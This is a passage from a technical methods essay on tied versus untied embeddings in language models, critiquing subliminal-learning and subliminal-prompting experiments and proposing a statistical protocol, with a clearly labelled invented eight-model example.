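Madl's paper is inconsistent about the orthogonal edit in Qwen3.5-0.8B. Madl reports that the collapse held across three Qwen seeds "despite its tied head" and includes the same edit in the digit experiment. But when discussing brand names, whose probability rose to 0.76 in Qwen, Madl writes that the tied head "precludes the isolated ablation". The appendix doesn't explain how the edit to the shared row worked. For a different experiment, it describes a student based on Qwen2.5-3B as untied with a frozen input matrix, so Madl separated the input and output roles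 there, as in the transplant.

It therefore remains unclear whether the Qwen edit changed the shared row or only a separate output copy.

The two versions should give the same result for the main measurement, because the input row matters only if the prompt contains the chosen token t, and a neutral prompt is unlikely to contain it. The collapse is therefore good evidence that the preference depends on the output row even in the tied model.

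The versions could differ in what the model writes after producing t, in perplexity on text that includes t, and in their behavior after any further training. For these measurements, the paper would need to specify which copy of the row changed.

### Predicting the transfer before training

Madl also tried to predict, before training the student, which tokens would transfer. The main score, called coverage, is the cosine between the student's first update and the total change that fine-tuning made to the teacher. A high value means the student starts by moving in the direction the teacher moved.

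AUROC is the probability that such a score is higher for a randomly chosen token that transfers than for a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 50 tokens per model, chosen without regard to their neighbours, coverage had an AUROC of 0.94 (95% interval 0.87 to 1.00) in the untied Pythia-1B and 0.49 (0.32 to 0.68) in the tied Qwen3.5-0.8B.

This gap may not be due to tying, because Madl warns that the two models also differ in tokenizer, architecture and scale. The number of tokens that transferred also differed, with 7 of 50 in Pythia and 20 of 50 in Qwen. If the coverage score was computed only over each model's body, it may also have measured different parts of the two models. Madl defines the body as everything except the output embedding. Taken literally, this definition includes Pythia's input matrix but excludes Qwen's, because Qwen uses the same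 matrix for output.

The high score in Pythia doesn't show what causes the transfer either. When Madl replaced the student with one from a separate training run, coverage fell by 0.18, but the transfer stayed about the same. Coverage can apparently rank tokens within one model while measuring something the transfer doesn't depend on.

A score based on overlap did no better. On the 50 tokens chosen without regard to overlap, its AUROC was 0.41 in Qwen and 0.58 in Pythia. It did identify the token with more transfer in all six matched pairs in Qwen, but those pairs came from a small set of tokens selected to have very different amounts of overlap. Removing the overlap stops the transfer in both models, even though the amount measured beforehand doesn't predict which tokens will transfer most.

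In another experiment, the student matched the teacher's scores on fixed random output rows instead of the usual ones. For all 16 sets of random rows, students that shared the teacher's starting weights acquired more of the preference than students from a different run. The effect was small, with average probabilities of 0.048 for the first group and 0.016 for the second. This test compares learned with random output rows, so it provides little evidence about tying. Madl left the more relevant test, training a model with tied embeddings from scratch, to future work.

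### Does the effect change with model size?

If a shortage of dimensions caused the transfer, larger models should show less of it, because their vectors have more dimensions while the vocabulary stays about the same size. Madl found no such decline. The table shows the probability of the masked token in some of the models tested.

| Model | Embeddings | Probability of t |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | untied | 0.02 |
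| Pythia-410M | untied | 0.51 |
| Pythia-1.4B | untied | 0.65 |
| Pythia-6.9B | untied | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | tied | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 270M | tied | 0.0006 |
| Gemma 3 1B | tied | 0.02 |

Both the highest and the lowest values come from tied models. Qwen3.5-0.8B and Gemma 3 1B have almost the same ratio of dimensions to tokens, 0.0041 and 0.0044, yet their results differ by a factor of about 40. Neither tying nor the shortage of dimensions can explain that gap. Part of the gap comes from the teachers, which were supposed to be fine-tuned until they gave t a probability of at least 0.20. The teacher for Gemma 3 1B reached only 0.19, and the one for Gemma 3 270M fell further short.

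Numerical precision also matters. When Madl stored the student's weights in a 16-bit format during training, the result fell from 0.51 to 0.04 in Pythia and from 0.79 to 0.16 in Qwen. Researchers who trained a tied model at one precision and an untied model at another could easily mistake this effect for an effect of tying.

*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) examined model size without training any students. It compared Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using prompts like those of Zur and colleagues with 18 animals and 1,110 numbers. For each animal, Velmurugan measured the cosine between the animal's output row and each number's output row, then correlated these cosines with the animal's scores after prompts to love each number.

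The average correlation fell from 0.188 in the smaller model to 0.108 in the larger one, with declines for 14 of the 18 animals. The 95% interval for the change was −0.127 to −0.035. Tying can't explain the fall, because both models are untied. If the smaller model had been tied, it would have been easy to mistakenly attribute the same difference to tying.

A less interesting explanation is that the two matrices differ partly in the size of the component common to all their rows. This component affects the cosines but not the predictions. Repeating the analysis after subtracting each matrix's average row from its rows would test this explanation.

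Velmurugan then tested which layer determines the model's answer. The method runs two prompts with different numbers, copies the residual stream at the answer position after a given layer from the first run into the second, and finishes the second run. If the animal scores then follow the first run, the copied vector controls the answer at that layer. In the table, 1 would mean full control and 0 would mean none.

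| Where the copy takes place | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Halfway through | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Near the end | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The copied vector gains control much earlier in the larger model, relative to its depth. The larger model has more layers left at the halfway point, but that does not fully explain the difference, because the values were still 0.59 and 0.95 when both models had eight layers left. An ablation halfway through would therefore interfere with different stages of computation in the two models, even though neither has tied embeddings.

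The logit lens, a direct readout, did not show this difference. When Velmurugan used it to read the animal's score after each layer, the scores became informative at about the same relative depth in both models. At least for these prompts, the output direction is evidently a poor guide to when the answer forms.

The relevance of these measurements to subliminal learning is less clear. Velmurugan compared them with published transfer results for 16 animals. The rank correlation with transfer was 0.56 for the similarity of output rows and 0.11 for how early the copied vector gained control. Neither correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the transfer results came from a single seed.

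Velmurugan also tested two small tied models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, to see whether an animal prompt makes a number more likely in the same cases where the number prompt makes the animal more likely. In the Llama models, the average correlation between the two effects was 0.109 and 0.085. In the Qwen models, it was −0.050 and −0.048 for three-digit numbers, so they did not show the positive association.

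This contrast can't be attributed to tying, because the Qwen models not only have tied embeddings but also belong to a different family, are much smaller, and use a tokenizer that splits numbers into digits. Llama 3.1 has a single token for "087", so its score depends on one output row. In Qwen3, the score combines three predictions, and each later prediction depends on the digits before it.

Combining those predictions differently can reverse the result. When Velmurugan pooled numbers of one, two and three digits and averaged the log-probability per digit, the correlations became positive, at 0.097 and 0.233. Adjusting for the number of digits made them negative again, at −0.049 and −0.032. The apparent association came from differences between short and long numbers, not from links between particular numbers and animals.

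## How should a comparison across tied and untied models be designed?

The comparison of Velmurugan's Llama and Qwen models couldn't isolate the effect of tying. Most comparisons of published models have the same problem, because developers often decide whether to tie the embeddings based on the model's size.

### Size and tying change together

Every dense Qwen3 model with up to 4 billion parameters is tied, and every one from 8 billion upwards is untied. ("Dense" means that the model uses all its parameters for every token.) Suppose that ablating an output direction does less damage in the larger models. The damage may shrink steadily with size, or it may drop at the switch from tied to untied. A researcher could try to separate the two by fitting

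effect = a + b log N + c T

where N is the number of parameters and T is 1 for tied models and 0 for untied ones. Across the six dense Qwen3 models, log N and T have a correlation of −0.86. The standard error of c is therefore nearly twice what it would be if size and tying were unrelated. The fit also assumes that the size trend is a straight line. If it really bends between 4 and 8 billion parameters, the bend will look like an effect of tying.

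Guha's measure of crowding among input embeddings shows how misleading a step can be.

| Family | Tied models | Untied models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.25 (0.6B), 0.21 (4B) | 0.06 (8B), 0.07 (32B) |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 0.28 (1B), 0.29 (3B) | 0.06 (8B), 0.04 (70B) |
| Gemma 2 | 0.35 (2B), 0.40 (9B), 0.09 (27B) | none |
| Gemma 3 | 0.42 (270M), 0.20 (1B), 0.09 (12B), 0.07 (27B) | none |

In Qwen3 and Llama, the score drops exactly where the embeddings become untied. But in Gemma 2 it drops by more between the 9 and 27 billion parameter models, which are both tied. A sudden fall between neighbouring sizes therefore doesn't require untying, and Guha leaves its cause open. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token, has narrower vectors than the tied Qwen3 4B model (2,048 coordinates against 2,560), but it is untied and scores 0.06. So width alone can't explain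 the drop in Qwen3, though total size still might.

Adding more families in which only the small models are tied doesn't separate the effect of tying from that of size. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters and explains that the 3B model is tied so that embeddings don't dominate its parameter count. Pooling this family with Qwen3 and Llama gives more data points, but the small models are still the tied ones. Gemma is tied at every size, as *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) points out, and Pythia is untied at every size. Including these two breaks the link between tying and size, but it confounds tying with family instead.

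### How many independent comparisons are there?

Models in the same family usually share a tokenizer, much of their training data and many design choices. If one of them reacts strongly to an ablation, the others probably will too, so six models from one family provide much less evidence than six models from six families. When all the models in a family are alike in tying, a standard formula gives the number of independent models that n related ones are worth:

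n / (1 + (k − 1) ρ)

Here k is the number of models per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With four families of six models and ρ = 0.8, the 24 models provide about as much information as 4.8 independent ones.

Public repositories overlap even more. Of the 291 that Liu and colleagues examined, 11 were copies of others, and fine-tuned or distilled models had inherited unusual embedding rows from the models they started from. A study that counted such derivatives separately would count the same matrix several times.

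Linguists have the same difficulty with related languages. *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load* (2021) warns that treating them as independent observations isn't statistically valid. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes one remedy, a hierarchical model that splits each result into a part common to the family and a part specific to the language. The same split works for language models, but four or five families are too few to estimate the variation between families well. In that case it is better to show each family's result separately and count how many show an effect in the same direction. Even with no real effect, five families would all agree by chance 2 times in 32, or about 6% of the time.

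Comparing more models doesn't remove confounding. In the 108 small models that Kulkarni and colleagues trained, the effective rank of the output matrix had a correlation of −0.70 with the loss. After they controlled for the training settings, the correlation shrank to −0.13, or to −0.26 in another of the paper's tables. They recommend comparing geometry only between models with matched training settings, which also makes sense for ablations.

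### Which pairs come closest to isolating tying?

Five contrasts are available. None is perfect, and they fail in different ways.

| Tied and untied model | What they share | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B and OLMo-1B-0724 | core architecture, size | version of the training data |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B | training data, approximate size | architecture details, vocabulary |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | tokenizer, number of layers and heads | size, possibly training data |
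| Kulkarni and colleagues' pairs | layers, data, training settings | parameter count; all are tiny |
| Batley and Saha's pair | layers, data and its order, seed | parameter count; short training |

The OLMo pair is the best choice for this comparison among published billion-parameter models. The two models were trained on different data, but this may matter little for geometry. When Kulkarni and colleagues replaced the Pile with another web dataset, the effective rank of the output matrix changed by about 1 percentage point, while tying changed it by about 7. Ablation results could depend more on data, because a model learns how to use a word from the texts that contain it. Each OLMo model also comes from a single training run, so nobody knows how much two tied runs would have differed.

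According to Lopardo and colleagues, GPT-Neo and Pythia share a codebase as well as their data, but one of their architectural differences matters for input ablation. Pythia's first feed-forward layer receives only the input vector, whereas GPT-Neo's also receives information that attention has brought from other positions, which may partly make up for a damaged vector. This alone could explain a difference in damage between the two models.

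Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B are convenient to compare layer by layer. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists 36 layers, 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads for both, so "after layer 9" means the same depth in each. But the 8B model's vectors have 60% more dimensions, and Lopardo and colleagues caution that the training data are not public and may not be identical.

Comparing models trained from scratch with tied and untied embeddings removes most of these differences, but such models are smaller. Kulkarni and colleagues' models have six layers, and even the largest pair has a perplexity of roughly 100. A model that predicts text so poorly may never have learned the mechanism under study. Batley and Saha's pair is the better candidate because it has 16 layers and a much lower loss. It was also trained without weight decay, which avoids a problem with rare tokens described below.

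Even this pair differs in more than tying, because the second matrix gives the untied model about 50% more parameters. A researcher can match the layers or the total number of parameters, but not both. Matching the layers is better for ablation, because the edits then happen at corresponding depths. The models' losses also differ much more early in training than at the end, so late checkpoints make a fairer comparison.

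Anyone training a new pair should train each version several times, so that the difference between the tied and untied models can be compared with the variation between runs of the same version. Checking first that both models can do the task is also worthwhile, because a pair in which neither model predicts "cat" after "The cat sat. The" can't be used to study how either makes that prediction.

### Comparing size trends between families

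When no good pair exists, a researcher can leave tied and untied models in separate families and compare how the effect changes with size. For family f, the fit is

effect = α_f + β_f log N

with N counting only the parameters outside the embeddings. The intercept α_f absorbs anything constant within the family, such as its tokenizer. The slopes β_f from all-tied families like Gemma 3 can then be set beside those from all-untied families like Pythia.

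Comparing slopes answers a narrower question than comparing a matched pair. Similar slopes suggest that tying doesn't change how the effect varies with model size, but tying could still raise the effect by the same amount at every size. That increase would be part of the family intercept α_f and couldn't be separated from the other differences between families.

The slopes are useful for checking a mixed family. If the effect falls by 0.2 with each doubling of size in the all-tied and all-untied families, a fall of about 0.2 between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B needs no further explanation, but a fall of 1.2 would be worth investigating.

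With few model families, even a perfect separation between tied and untied slopes proves little. Four families can be divided into two tied and two untied in six ways, and two of those put the two steepest slopes in the same group, so perfect separation happens by chance a third of the time. With four families of each kind, the chance is 2 in 70, or about 3%. Each family's slope is also uncertain. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) measured the similarity of the input and output matrices in Pythia models from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found a flat trend with size, but it had too few models to rule out a real trend.

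### A protocol

1. Decide what the study estimates. "The effect of ablating u_t" could mean the loss of the output role alone or the total damage from the edit, and in a tied model these are different quantities. Velmurugan lists, for each question, the measurement that answers it and the result that would undermine the answer. Testing the analysis on one model first is also wise. Velmurugan's original estimate of how far a copied vector controls the answer failed a test with shuffled data, because the same term appeared on both sides of the calculation. The replacement was fixed before the 70-billion-parameter model was run.

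2. Record the tying status and the final gain of every checkpoint, along with any logit cap, centring or change of precision. For each test token, also record the cosine between e_t and the exact output direction, since it determines how much of the input vector a projection removes. If the models run on different hardware, repeat one of them on both. Velmurugan did this with the 8B model, and the main correlation moved by less than 0.001, against a difference of 0.08 between the two model sizes.

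3. Choose tokens that exist as single tokens in every tokenizer, and match them for frequency and for similarity to their neighbours. A simple measure of the latter is the average cosine between a token's output row and its ten nearest rows, after subtracting the mean row. This matters because a projection lowers the logits of similar tokens too. Leave out tokens whose similarity differs widely between models.

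Very short input vectors need a separate check. Liu and colleagues found tokens that ordinary text can produce but whose input vectors are shorter than 10⁻⁶ in 67 of 190 untied repositories and in none of the 101 tied ones. If a token never occurs in the training text, weight decay keeps shrinking its input vector in an untied model, whereas in a tied model the output gradients keep the shared vector at a normal length. Deleting such a token's input row removes almost nothing from an untied model, so it would invalidate the mirror control.

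4. Sweep the layers. Start the projection before the first layer, after a quarter, a half and three quarters of the layers, and after the last one. Compare the models at equal relative depth and again with equal numbers of layers remaining, as Velmurugan did. A difference caused by input damage should shrink as the projection starts later.

5. Restrict the positions. Run each edit at every position and then only where the model predicts the answer. Vary whether the prompt mentions the token or a similar word, as in the four-arm experiment.

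6. Add placebo directions. A random direction should remove about as much of the residual stream as û does, since a typical random direction removes very little. In a tied model it still leaves every input vector almost intact, so a further placebo should project out the output row of another word in the prompt. That shows how much the prediction of "cat" suffers when the model can't read some other word. As a check on the code, an edit of size zero should change nothing at all.

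7. Normalize the effect sizes. A fall of 2 in the log-odds is half of what a token with a logit 4 above the average has to lose, but only a fifth for one that is 10 above. Report the raw fall and this fraction, and decide in advance to exclude tokens whose logits are too close to the average for the fraction to be stable.

A simple median over tokens is safer than a more elaborate index. Saldaña Ulloa built an index to measure whether ablations damage a model's comprehension and production separately, but eventually withdrew it. A few ablations did enormous damage, so after ordinary rescaling the index mostly reflected whichever kind of damage was larger. Converting the damage to ranks fixed this but capped the scores, and random results also reached the cap. The comprehension and production scores also both included the target's log-probability, which was enough to make them appear related,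 so studies shouldn't correlate two measurements that share a logit.

Quantities that tying fixes in advance don't belong in an average. Saldaña Ulloa, for example, used the tied models GPT-2 and OPT only to mark the top of a 0-to-1 scale of input–output similarity. The untied Pythia models scored between 0.23 and 0.35.

8. Analyse by family. Average over tokens within each model, compare models within each family, and only then compare families. Resampling the tokens gives an interval for those models and that kind of token. It says nothing about how another family would behave, a limit that Velmurugan also states.

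### An invented suite of eight models

The models and results in this example are invented. Family A is tied at 4 billion parameters and untied at 8 billion. Family B is always tied and family C always untied. D is a matched pair with the same layers, and its figures are averages over three training runs of each version.

The study measures how strongly a model relies on u_t to predict t when the text has already mentioned t. Of the 60 common nouns in the initial list, 52 remain after matching. The table shows the average fall in log-odds after full projection and after the output-only edit from the four-arm experiment, each minus the fall from a random placebo.

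| Model | Embeddings | Full projection | Output only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 4B | tied | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| A, 8B | untied | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| B, 1B | tied | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| B, 8B | tied | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| C, 1B | untied | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| C, 8B | untied | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| D | tied | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| D | untied | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.1 |

Someone who ran only the full projection would find a larger effect in all four tied models than in any untied one. If the eight models were independent, this would happen by chance only 3% of the time, so they might report that tied models rely more on their output directions. The output-only column doesn't support that, because its averages are 2.3 for the tied models and 2.2 for the untied ones.

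Size doesn't explain the result of the full projection either. In family B the effect falls by 0.6 between 1 and 8 billion parameters, or 0.2 per doubling. In family A it falls by 1.2 in a single doubling. The output-only effect in family A falls by 0.1, compared with the drop of about 0.17 we would expect from families B and C.

The remaining steps show where the extra damage in the tied models comes from. Suppose that in the 4B model the difference of 1.3 between the two edits shrinks to 0.4 when the projection starts after a quarter of the layers, and to 0.1 when it affects only the answer position. Both changes let the model process the earlier mention of the token normally, so most of the 1.3 would be input damage.

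The matched pair leaves one question open. After the output-only edit, the tied version of D loses 2.9 and the untied version 2.6. If separate runs of the same version have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of this difference is

0.2 × √(1/3 + 1/3) = 0.16

so a difference of 0.3 could easily be chance. Ten runs of each version would bring the standard error down to 0.09. Adding another hundred tokens wouldn't help much, because the uncertainty comes from the training runs.

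### How to read the results

Equal results can be as hard to interpret as unequal ones. Suppose full projection reduces performance by 2.5 in both a tied and an untied model. In the untied model, the whole drop may come from the output role, while in the tied model 1.5 comes from that role and 1.0 from damage to the input embeddings. The two models would then rely on the output direction to different degrees, even though their total drops are equal.

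| Result | Reading | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Only tied models show the effect, and it vanishes when the edit changes only the output copy | Input damage | Little, provided the output edit really lowers the token's logit |
| Only tied models show the effect, and it survives the output-only edit | Tied models may rely more on the output direction | Family, size and training could also explain it; a matched pair is the next step |
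| A matched pair differs after the output-only edit, by clearly more than separate training runs do | Tying changed what the model learned | Whether larger models behave the same way |
| Tied and untied models from several families show the same effect after the output-only edit | The mechanism doesn't require tying | Tying may still change its strength |
| Tied and untied models show the same effect after full projection | None yet | Input damage may hide weaker reliance on the output direction |
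| Only untied models show the effect | None yet | Family differences, or a tied model that performs the task in another way |
| The effect drops where a family becomes untied, and all-tied families drop as much at similar sizes | Size may be a sufficient explanation | Tying may contribute a little |
| The effect drops where a family becomes untied, but not at similar sizes in other families | Tying is a plausible cause | The developer may have changed something else at that size |
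| The effect in tied models disappears when the projection starts after the early layers | The early layers need something along the direction | It could be the input vector or something those layers compute; editing only the input copy tells them apart |
| A placebo produces the same difference between tied and untied models | One group is more fragile in general | Whether the output direction has any effect of its own |
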